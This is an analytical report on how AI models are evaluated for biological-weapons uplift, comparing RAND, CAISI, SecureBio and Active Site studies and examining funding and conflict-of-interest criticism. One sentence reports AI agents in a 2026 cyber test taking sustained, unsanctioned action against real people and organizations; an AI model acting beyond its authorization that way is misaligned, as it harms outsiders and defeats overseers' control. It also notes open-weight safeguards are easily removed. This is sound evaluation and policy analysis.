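Staff move between different kinds of institutions. Patricia Paskov, the evaluation researcher whom RAND profiled, now directs standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Steph Guerra came to RAND from the government.

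The institutions also hire one another and work together. SecureBio has a research contract with CAISI. SecureBio says that it and GovAI, a policy research institute, belong to a consortium that will build biological tests for the European Commission over three years. UK AISI ran a study with Irregular on how much computing an evaluator must use before a model shows its full hacking ability. Gryphon Scientific had worked for RAND, Anthropic and OpenAI.

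Two reports from different kinds of institution may have the same funder, question writers and graders, so an official who wants a second opinion should ask about all three.

### Institutes and the administration of the day

CAISI's experience in 2026 is the best evidence against relying on a government institute alone. In April, the White House forced out CAISI's new leader, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May, the announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. In June, officials including the national cyber director told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

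CAISI kept testing models internally, and the Kimi K3 assessment still came out in July. By November, however, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described a tiny office with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. The administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

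An FFRDC's long-term agreement protects it better from this sort of treatment. But its sponsor can still stop it from publishing, and CAISI's testers at least kept their access to the models.

UK AISI is in a stronger position than CAISI. Transformer put its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. But UK AISI has no regulatory powers, so its access to models depends on agreements with companies, most of them American.

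During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents under the institute's control took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, and the institute has since had to tighten its security. Los Alamos and Livermore have handled dangerous materials for decades, and that experience may matter more as the models become better at carrying out attacks.

Neither the British institute nor a specialist evaluator can tell US officials what a model reveals about classified American weapons programs. That work remains with CAISI and the national laboratories. But SecureBio does not need an administration's permission to publish, so it could still report what it had found in GPT-5.6 Sol when the White House silenced CAISI. A donor-funded think tank could have done the same.

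## Whether the findings hold up

The freedom to publish has also let RAND issue papers that seem to contradict each other. In January 2024, Mouton and colleagues found no measurable difference between attack plans that teams wrote with an AI model and those written without one. In June 2025, Brent and McKelvey argued in a RAND working paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, that existing safety assessments underestimate the danger. RAND published the final version that December.

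The two papers differ in the models tested, the questions asked and the methods used. The difference in questions explains most of their disagreement.

### Two papers, two questions

Mouton's teams used chatbots from the summer of 2023. Brent and McKelvey held conversations with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the disagreement may come from a year of progress in the models, but neither paper can show how much, because neither team gave both generations the same test.

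Mouton and colleagues asked whether a model helps people more than the internet alone does, while Brent and McKelvey asked whether a model can accurately guide someone through the work. Their test case was recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA that anyone could order commercially, and they judged that all three models gave accurate guidance. In the bicycle example, a mechanic would check a model's answer on how to fix slipping gears. The model could pass even if a repair manual would have worked just as well, so the test doesn't measure uplift. By Mouton and colleagues' definition, the poliovirus conversations are an anecdotal evaluation.

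Brent and McKelvey's case rests mostly on argument rather than measurement. Many safety assessments assume that making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge, hands-on skill that is hard to put into words and that a chatbot therefore can't supply. Brent and McKelvey argue that much of this skill can be put into words. They break technical success into elements that a model can describe, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and use the poliovirus conversations to show models describing them.

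Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who made explosives for a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training and learned what he needed online. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, they give him a whole chapter and claim that his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory work needed to handle animal viruses.

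Breivik's case shows what a determined amateur can do without an AI model, so it is evidence about the control group, who have only the internet. If the internet was enough for him, a model might have added little. His case is also a single success, and nobody can tell how high the barrier is without knowing how many people tried something similar and gave up.

A test that finds no uplift in planning is reassuring partly because people assume that the difficulty of laboratory work would stop most attackers anyway. If Brent and McKelvey are right about tacit knowledge, that assumption is less safe than it seems. They also point out that benchmarks overlook how models might help people who are already skilled. This fits OpenAI's 2024 trial, in which biologists with doctorates gained more from GPT-4 than students did.

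Their conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, though. In the summary of the final version, Brent and McKelvey write that models are "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons." They showed models giving accurate instructions for one part of such a project. Steph Guerra told a RAND interviewer that getting information out of a model is "one small step" on a long path that also includes obtaining materials, testing the agent, turning it into a weapon and releasing it.

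RAND labels the two papers differently. The 2024 red-team study is a research report, a series that RAND describes as peer-reviewed research findings. The final version of Brent and McKelvey's paper is in the Expert Insights series, which RAND says presents "perspectives on timely policy issues." A perspective deserves less weight than an experiment, even when the perspective is more recent. Ella Guest, who co-wrote the red-team study, and Greg McKelvey later worked together on a RAND study of whether models can design DNA.

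### What models know

Much of the newer evidence comes from benchmarks. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 ten times on each of eight benchmarks, covering subjects from genetics to virology, and found dramatic improvement over the period. RAND published its own comparison that year as a working paper, *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models* (listed in RAND's *Grant Ellison*). Judging by its title, it concerns what models know. Such comparisons can rank models and show how quickly they improve, but they cannot measure uplift.

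RAND's researchers acknowledge this limit. In a later study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) wrote that knowledge benchmarks "generally have low external validity to assessing risk," meaning that scores are a poor guide to what would happen outside the test.

Benchmarks also wear out. Once every new model gets a question right, the question can no longer show which model is better or what has changed. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, published in August, examined which questions still separate models. They used item response theory, a statistical method that examiners developed for human tests. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question of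 difficulty b correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

Suppose one model has an ability of 1, another has an ability of 2, and every question has a discrimination (a) of 2. On an easy question with a difficulty of −1, the weaker model succeeds 98% of the time and the stronger one almost always, so researchers learn almost nothing about the difference between them. On a question with a difficulty of 1.5, the weaker model succeeds 27% of the time and the stronger one 73%. A benchmark made up mostly of easy questions would give the two models similar averages despite the large difference in ability.

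Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but that a group of harder ones still is. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks," so a modest rise in a model's average score could conceal a large rise on the tasks that matter most. The analysis can identify the tasks on which models have recently improved, but the claim that those tasks matter to an attacker still rests on expert judgment.

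### What models can do alone

RAND also tested AI agents on two kinds of biological work. Its *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide*, published on February 3, 2026, reports how eight models handled turning a digital genetic sequence into physical DNA, a step that might hold up an attacker. The models had to design DNA segments for a benchtop DNA synthesizer, a machine that makes short pieces of DNA to order, and write the laboratory instructions. They worked through a simulated version of the machine's controls.

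Their targets were a harmless protein that glows green and a single segment of the influenza virus's genome, which is not enough to make a virus. The models came from three developers:

| Developer | Older models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, o3 | GPT-5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |

*Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), another post on the same blog, reports that the older models consistently missed one step, so their DNA pieces would not have joined correctly. The three newest models reliably produced designs that passed every check, including expert review.

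That is a sharp change within about a year, though it is smaller than it sounds. A person with some training could fix the older models' mistake with a few lines of code, so the improvement matters most to someone who would not have noticed the mistake.

RAND also had one design made and tested in a laboratory. Bacteria carrying the DNA glowed green under ultraviolet light, and the agent's instructions had needed only minor changes. This is better evidence than a score on a computer-based test, but the agent ran on o3, one of the older models that usually got the step wrong. The result shows that a model's design can work but doesn't show how often. RAND did not run the same laboratory test on the newest models' more reliable designs. The researchers acknowledged that they had tested only one way of assembling DNA and could not show what a person and an agent might achieve together.

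The second study, which Lee and colleagues published on June 25, 2026, concerned specialized biological software. Some of these programs design new proteins or predict how a virus might evolve. They help make medicines and vaccines, but they usually take expertise to run. An agent that could run them for a novice would lower that barrier.

The researchers tested seven models released between February and April 2026: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. They first asked each model which program suited a given job, using 61 questions. Each question had a multiple-choice and an open-ended form, and each model answered both forms three times. The multiple-choice form offered 53 programs, so guessing would have earned a few percent. On 32 questions that described a job in the abstract, six of the seven models scored above 80% in the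 multiple-choice form. On the other 29, which described a realistic and somewhat risky project, every model did worse, even after allowing for refusals.

Lee and colleagues caution that the two sets contained different questions, so the second may have been harder. They also write that the realistic questions "measure the marginal uplift LLM Agents may provide," but this is a mistake because nobody took this test without a model.

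The researchers then had the agents operate two of the programs. In one task, an agent had to recreate a set of predictions from published research and combine them into a single number, which had to be almost exactly right. In the other, it had to set up and run a program that redesigns a protein. Most agents could do both, but not every time. Many failures came from a single data-handling mistake, and the researchers thought a careful human user, even one new to the software, would probably have caught many of them. Adding more biological background to the request did not reliably help.

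Each agent attempted the first task ten times for each combination of protein and prompt wording. Ten attempts can show that a model sometimes succeeds, but a model that succeeds in eight of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The work was done entirely on computers, and the researchers said prominently that they did not check whether any redesigned protein would work.

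SecureBio's benchmark for agents compares them with human experts, which neither RAND study does. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave agents three tasks, including designing DNA fragments and writing code to operate laboratory robots, and checked some of the work in a laboratory. Every agent beat the median expert on the three tasks. This supports RAND's finding that agents are becoming competent at this kind of work, and it is a harder test than a comparison with last year's models. But a comparison with experts doesn't show whether the agents would help a novice.

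### What refusals hide

Models refused some requests in both RAND studies, as they had in the 2023 red-team study. In the DNA study, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused every request about the influenza segment, so Gemini 3 Pro was the only one of the three newest models that could have shown its ability on a viral sequence. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the finding comes entirely from the harmless protein. Even for that protein, o3 and Claude Opus 4 refused about half the time, according to *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis*.

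In the software study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused every request that involved a Lassa virus protein. Lee and colleagues had expected these two models to be among the most capable, and they acknowledged that they could not test them adequately on that part of the work. They used the versions sold to the public, so their results, like those of the red-team study, show what an ordinary customer would get and may understate the models' knowledge.

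Refusals protect the public only if people can't get around them, and neither team of RAND researchers claimed that this was the case. The DNA researchers made no serious attempt to get around the safeguards and warned against treating the refusals as effective protection. In the software study, the three models that anyone can download refused much less often than the others and did about as well on the abstract questions.

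Guerra's team studied such open-weight models separately. She told RAND in 2026 that the "few" they had evaluated were "quite comparable" to frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. She gave no model names or scores in the interview, so her statement alone is hard to check, though the results on abstract questions are consistent with it. The comparison may hold for biology but not for other fields. When CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking skills in July 2026, it found the model well behind the leading American ones.

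If she is right about both points, an official can learn fairly little from a refusal by GPT-5.5 about what a determined person could obtain. That strengthens the case for measuring what the models can do without safeguards. It also means that even a careful study of a single model leaves out the attacker's freedom to choose another.

### Novices at the bench

Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest direct test of uplift in a laboratory. The test took place from June to August 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, reported the results in February 2026. One of the paper's two senior authors works at METR, RAND's partner in Canary. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the test. The forum is a joint body of AI companies,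 so companies whose models were tested helped to fund it. The forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorized publication, but Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the design. They thank four RAND researchers, including Ella Guest, for help with the study.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and any frontier model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers off. Everyone worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They got safety training and a short course on using language models, but no instruction in biology. The five tasks used harmless materials to model the making of a virus.

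The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with a model, 4 completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without one (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.76).

The trial could not establish that the models were useless. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. The actual rates were so low that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the roughly twofold difference the trial was designed to find. The researchers estimated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

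Other measures favored the models. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of the people with a model succeeded against 55% of the others (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). The researchers tested four such tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125. People with a model were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that made up the tasks, but the steps are not independent evidence, because the same people were measured throughout and had to pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones.

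Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That is consistent with a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for these novices with these models.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with a model came to think that it had helped them less, while those without one became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, above any single model. In 2023, the RAND team that was happiest with its chatbot wrote the lowest-scoring plan among the main twelve. Guerra, who watched models answer questions about biological attacks during federal tests, has described their answers as creative, fluent and confident. The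 trial suggests that such impressions, even if accurate, are a poor basis for judging how much the models help.

### Where the results agree and clash

These studies used quite different comparisons, and most of their apparent conflicts come from that.

| Study | Who did the task | Compared with | Work checked in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team study, 2024 | Teams writing attack plans | Teams with only the internet | No |
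| Brent and McKelvey, 2025 | Models, in conversation with the authors | Nothing | No |
| DNA design, 2026 | Models alone | Older models | One design |
| Biological software, 2026 | Models alone | Other models | No |
| Ellison and colleagues, 2026 | Models alone, on benchmarks | Other models | No |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Models alone | Human experts | Some of it |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Novices with only the internet | Yes |

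Only the studies in the first and last rows measure uplift, and neither found a significant effect. The rest measure what models can do, and found considerable and growing capabilities. These results are compatible because a model may be able to do something that a novice can't get it to do or can't make use of.

The trial and the DNA study found similar mistakes by AI models. In the trial, novices struggled to assemble DNA because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These were mostly models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, which the RAND researchers also caught making mistakes. RAND reports that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have since overcome a similar weakness. If Active Site repeated its trial with those models or newer ones, novices might well do better at assembling DNA. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of the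 trial.

The trial's results conflict more directly with the view that tacit knowledge is no real barrier, although they do not refute it. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive, a skill that people usually learn from a mentor. That was more than the researchers had expected, and it supports Brent and McKelvey. But more than nine in ten participants in each group failed to finish the core tasks, after up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory that somebody else had stocked. The novices preferred videos, which suggests that some laboratory skill is easier to show than to describe.

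Results also differ between laboratory and computer-based tests. Zhang reported in 2026 that novices with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks, far more than the factor of 1.4 in the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for gaps of this kind. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Their participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with a model never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, which makes lack of practice a less convincing explanation. A third possibility is that participants in a laboratory still have to carry out the procedure after the model has answered.

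Critics of this literature agree that it is thin but draw opposite conclusions about the risk. Peppin and colleagues called the existing studies nascent, often speculative and limited in method, and concluded that current models pose no immediate risk. Brent and McKelvey also thought the methods inadequate, but they concluded that the risk is already here. The evidence is too weak to support either conclusion with much confidence. Acting before it is complete is still justified if the precautions impose little burden and the possible harm is very large.

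RAND has moved toward the second camp. In an August 2026 press release about its strategy for preventing AI-assisted attacks, RAND (2026) quoted Guerra saying that AI "is lowering the technical, operational and motivational barriers" to bioweapons. RAND's 2026 tests support the technical part, at least for work on a computer. Its published test of operational planning dates from 2023 and found no significant gain, and none of its tests measured whether a model makes anyone more willing to attack. Guerra herself had described motivation as hard to assess. The strategy may still be sensible, but its opening claim is partly a forecast.

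### What would settle it

The most direct remedy would be to repeat the 2023 red-team study with enough teams and current models, though one strong model would suffice. RAND (2024) wanted to make the test more sensitive, partly by adding models, but adding models would not help unless the number of teams also grew, because each model would otherwise have fewer teams.

If teams still vary as much as they did in 2023, a study of forty teams, half of them with the model, would have about a 90% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.8 points, the largest benefit that the original results could not rule out. Adding twenty teams with a version that does not refuse would separate the model's abilities from the effect of its safeguards. Together, the sixty teams would need up to 14,400 hours, four times the original effort. The teams should be able to use the model as an agent, as a capable attacker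 now would. The graders should not know which plans came from teams with a model, and RAND should announce in advance how large a gain would count as dangerous. Some teams should have no biologist and be compared with a control group that also has none, which the 2023 study lacked.

RAND could run such a study through Canary, but so far its testing of AI and biology has mostly moved toward automated tests, which cost less per model. These are a reasonable way to monitor models, but no number of them will answer the question that Mouton and colleagues asked.

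A rerun would still measure only written plans. Learning whether people can carry them out would also require a bigger or better-targeted repeat of the laboratory trial. With completion rates as low as Active Site saw, detecting a doubling would take about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as it had. The Los Alamos team recommended tasks so hard that almost nobody in the control group can finish them. Active Site's trial shows the drawback of such tasks, which reveal very little when almost nobody in either group finishes. A trial would get more information from the same number of people if it scored how far each person got and set that score as the main outcome beforehand. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the 2025 result a snapshot and recommends repeating such studies regularly.

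Neither benchmarks nor past trials have shown whether people do better with a model that scores much higher on the hard benchmark tasks that Ellison and colleagues identified. A trial could test this by comparing such a model with a much weaker one. If people with the stronger model did clearly better, evaluators could use those tasks as a rough early warning for later models. If they did not, a rising score on those tasks would be a weak reason for alarm.

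## Who pays, and whether it shapes the findings

RAND could probably afford a larger version of its red-team study. Sixty teams might need 14,400 hours, which would cost about $2.2 million at an assumed $150 an hour, not counting design and grading. One funder has given RAND many times that amount since 2023. Critics say this money has shaped what RAND tells the government about AI. The same funder supports several of the evaluators that an official might ask for a second opinion, so the criticism, if true, would apply to them too.

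### Open Philanthropy's gifts

The funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through the foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped the couple give more than $4 billion to causes ranging from malaria to housing, and had funded work on AI safety since 2015.

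The table lists Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND for emerging technology. The first appears in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* and the fifth in its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Open Philanthropy gave no date for the second, but Senator Ted Cruz later put the total for 2023 at $16 million, which matches the first two gifts combined. The entry for the last gift comes from Longterm Wiki's copy of the funder's grants database.

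| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training, research fund |
| Later in 2023 | $10.5 million | Technology policy training, RAND's graduate school, a China research center, research fund |
| July 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training, research fund |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as the $10.5 million |
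| September 2025 | $10 million | Canary |

Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND add up to $37 million, or roughly $15 million a year. That is around 3% of RAND's revenue, which was $469.7 million in fiscal 2025. Open Philanthropy's share of RAND's AI budget must be much larger, but outsiders cannot calculate it because some of the money went to the graduate school and the China center. Separately, the Audacious Project granted about $38 million for Canary. METR received about $17 million of that, which leaves about $21 million for RAND.

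Open Philanthropy does not formally choose RAND's studies. It gave the first five gifts to Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, to spend at his discretion, and recorded that he had assigned the whole $6 million to the center that later became part of RAND CAST. Open Philanthropy said it made the 2024 gift partly because it was impressed by his earlier work at the intelligence agencies' research arm, in the White House, and at CSET, the institute he founded at Georgetown. It had paid for much of that work. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

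A donor can reasonably fund people whose judgment it already trusts, but this means it can get research that suits its views without ever interfering in a study.

### What RAND discloses

The 2024 red-team report credited gifts from RAND's supporters and income from RAND's operations, without naming any donor. RAND now names donors, as it did for *Managing Risks, Preserving Progress* (2026), a webinar about AI and biological weapons funded by RAND's own investments and unrestricted gifts from seven donors: Robert J. Abernethy, Gabriela and David Porges, Longview, The Stone Effective Giving Fund, Vanguard Charitable, Silicon Valley Community Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust.

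The new statement is better, but some of the names in it do not identify the donors. National Philanthropic Trust, Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable manage accounts from which other people recommend gifts. RAND identifies the adviser in one case, noting that National Philanthropic Trust gave "as recommended by Coefficient Giving." Longview is presumably Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and was supported by Coefficient Giving in its early years.

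The seven names in the webinar's statement are also the full list of unrestricted donors of $100,000 or more in RAND's *How We're Funded*, which covers fiscal 2025. The statement therefore names every large unrestricted donor, whether or not their money paid for the work. A similar list in the 2024 report would not have shown who paid for the red-team study. Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts financed a RAND research fund on emerging technology, and the study would have suited that fund, so a connection is possible but not established.

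Canary's main backer, the Audacious Project, is also hard to find. *How We're Funded* does not list it by name among the funders, perhaps because the donors it brings together pay RAND directly.

RAND as a whole received about 71% of its revenue from federal agencies, more than half of that from the Pentagon and other national security agencies. Contributions and foundation grants made up about 19%, and private companies supplied 0.6%. Microsoft, listed with "Netherlands" after its name, is the only major AI developer among the corporate clients RAND names. This supports Kevin Wei's claim that RAND's AI centers were financially independent of industry, if "industry" means companies and not the people who own shares in them.

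### One donor, many evaluators

Open Philanthropy also funds much of the small network around RAND. Besides its grant to SecureBio, it recommended $2.4 million for FAR AI, a research group, to study alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It also recommended about $23.2 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes a movement to do as much good as possible with limited money. Many people in that movement give great weight to catastrophes that AI might cause. Open Philanthropy also funds the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI specialists in federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Cruz noted that Matheny sat on Horizon's board.

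Not all of Open Philanthropy's grantees share its worries about AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*, it gave $863,143 for a project led by Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the skeptical book *AI Snake Oil*, to measure how well AI can do AI research. The grant came from an open call for tests of AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. One grant doesn't balance the rest, but it is some evidence that the funder doesn't support only people who agree with it.

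Moskovitz also had a financial interest in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models need testing. He was a major investor in its first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner. At least $18.5 million of the gifts to RAND came before the transfer. If the charity still holds the shares, Moskovitz no longer stands to profit personally, but the amount his charity can give away still rises and falls with Anthropic's value.

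### The case critics made

Politico published the first prominent criticism in December 2023, six weeks after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. It reported that a senior RAND scientist and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section that required developers to test their models and report the results. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts, which come from Cruz's letter of September 2024, indicate that RAND advised on the order before Biden signed it, but they differ on how much of the text RAND wrote.

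According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), a summary of Politico's article, RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, also defended the principle, saying that RAND exists to conduct research and share it and its expertise with policymakers. That is a fair description of what think tanks do, and a White House that wanted rules on biological risks would naturally have consulted RAND. But RAND also tests models, so it had an interest in rules that made testing more important. It had that interest even if its intentions were good and even though the president signed the order, and readers of RAND's later work on testing should know about it.

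DailyAI wrote that the 2023 money was earmarked for AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy describes the money's purposes more broadly, listing emerging technology, security priorities, China and the graduate school, and leaves the choice to Matheny.

Politico returned to the subject in February 2024 with an article on billionaires' funding of lobbying about AI risk. In VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*, other critics objected less to influence than to the focus on possible future catastrophes, which they argued draws attention away from measurable present harms such as bias, misinformation and ordinary hacking. A companion article, *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, traced effective altruism's connections and drew on an interview with Sella Nevo, now the head of RAND CAST.

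### The House letter

On December 14, 2023, six members of the House science committee, three from each party, wrote to the director of NIST, the federal standards agency. NIST was setting up the AI testing body now called CAISI and could give grants to outside organizations. The lawmakers doubted that AI safety research was ready for the money, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023). They called findings in the field "often self-referential" and said experts in the relevant subjects had not criticized them enough. They also warned against research that relied on invalid tests or was shielded from scrutiny by corporate secrecy, and asked for a briefing on how NIST would award grants.

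Nextgov did not mention RAND in its account of the letter. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) made that connection two weeks later. Whatever the lawmakers had in mind, their standards apply well to the red-team study that RAND published the following month. The study did well on criticism by experts, since Mouton and colleagues named their reviewers and published their scores, but badly on corporate secrecy, since they did not name the two models they tested.

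RAND does not seem to have become a large NIST contractor. NIST is not on RAND's list of clients that commissioned at least $100,000 of work active in fiscal 2025. The only Commerce Department agency on that list is the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

### Senator Cruz's letter

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on September 13, 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He asked RAND, within two weeks, to explain its part in the executive order, identify everyone who had worked on it, and list its federal grants and contracts on AI and misinformation since January 2021. Much of the letter accuses the Biden administration of censoring social media and treats RAND's work on misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security as part of that effort.

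On AI, he argued that RAND had close ties to Anthropic and OpenAI, that these companies would benefit from heavy regulation, and that RAND had helped write it. He pointed out that the order included all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to senators in September 2023. The overlap is weak evidence of secret influence, because Alstott had made the recommendations in public about six weeks before the order, and White House staff could have taken them from his testimony.

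Cruz's figure of $16 million from Open Philanthropy was right, but he was wrong to call the foundation "the charitable arm of these AI companies." Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic, but the foundation gave away his and Tuna's money, not Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

Cruz's most serious charge was that Matheny was one of the five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect some of the company's directors, and a majority of them within four years. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, confirms that Matheny was one of the initial trustees, whom the company's board chose. It describes the trustees as financially disinterested and says they serve one-year terms.

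But Matheny had left nine months before Cruz wrote. He stepped down in December 2023 to preempt conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a later Anthropic page quoted in the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The mistake is easy to understand because Cruz cited the original announcement, which still names Matheny and doesn't mention his departure.

Cruz would have had a stronger case if he had written about the autumn of 2023. The letter dates Anthropic's announcement to September 19, and Biden signed the order on October 30. While RAND was advising the White House on rules for AI developers, Matheny, its chief executive, was helping to oversee one of them. RAND was also preparing its red-team report, and because it never named the models, nobody outside can tell whether one of them was Anthropic's. As a trustee, Matheny had no financial interest in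 Anthropic, but he did have a duty to its mission. He was right to resign, but it would have been better to do so before RAND worked on the order.

Anthropic later announced that Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, had joined the trust, as Matheny had. If his think tank ever evaluates Claude, it will face the same question.

The Washington Examiner raised a related complaint in April 2026. Using documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, it reported that Matheny, while working in the White House in 2021 and 2022, had hired Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Buchanan then helped design limits on exporting advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Some critics call the arrangement a conflict of interest, but the government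 reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, so CSET's donor was not paying him to write policy. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule, answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and worked for American leadership in AI throughout his career. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

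### Do the results show it?

RAND usually answers such criticism by saying that its clients, donors and grantmakers "have no influence over research findings or recommendations," as it wrote beneath the 2026 webinar. RAND's *Philanthropically Supported Research* adds that findings rest on data and evidence and so do not necessarily reflect donors' preferences. Readers can partly check these assurances against the published record.

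The red-team study is evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy was paying for alarming findings. The funder worries about AI-assisted catastrophes, but the study found that the models of 2023 gave no measurable help. RAND released it in January 2024, a month after Politico's first article, when more dramatic results would have supported the order RAND had just advised on.

The result may have suited other interests, though. AI companies gave RAND access to the models, and reassuring results would have pleased them. Moskovitz still owned his stake in Anthropic, and a finding that chatbots were harmless would not have hurt its value. Anyone determined to find a motive can find one for either result, which is a good reason to look at more than one study. These are the controlled trials whose funding and results are both known:

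| Trial | Who paid | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's red-team study, 2024 | RAND's donors and operating income | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | The developer itself | Gains that were not significant |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | Los Alamos's own research program | Too small to establish a difference |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | An industry body and two philanthropies | No significant difference on the main outcome |

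A donor-supported think tank, a developer, a federal laboratory and a nonprofit with some industry money all found no significant main effect. We would expect this if funders had no influence, but we would also expect it from small trials, which usually fail to detect a moderate effect no matter who runs them. Their agreement does rule out the crude possibility that donors' money reliably produces frightening results.

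RAND's tone has grown more alarmed since then, in Brent and McKelvey's paper and in the 2026 strategy. The change brought RAND closer to its donor's view while the gifts were arriving. The models also improved greatly in that time, which could have changed the minds of researchers with no donor. The RAND studies that found the newest models designing DNA correctly included laboratory or automated checks, which a donor's wishes would not affect. Any donor influence is more likely to be in the claims that rest on judgment, such as how much a new skill matters to an attacker.

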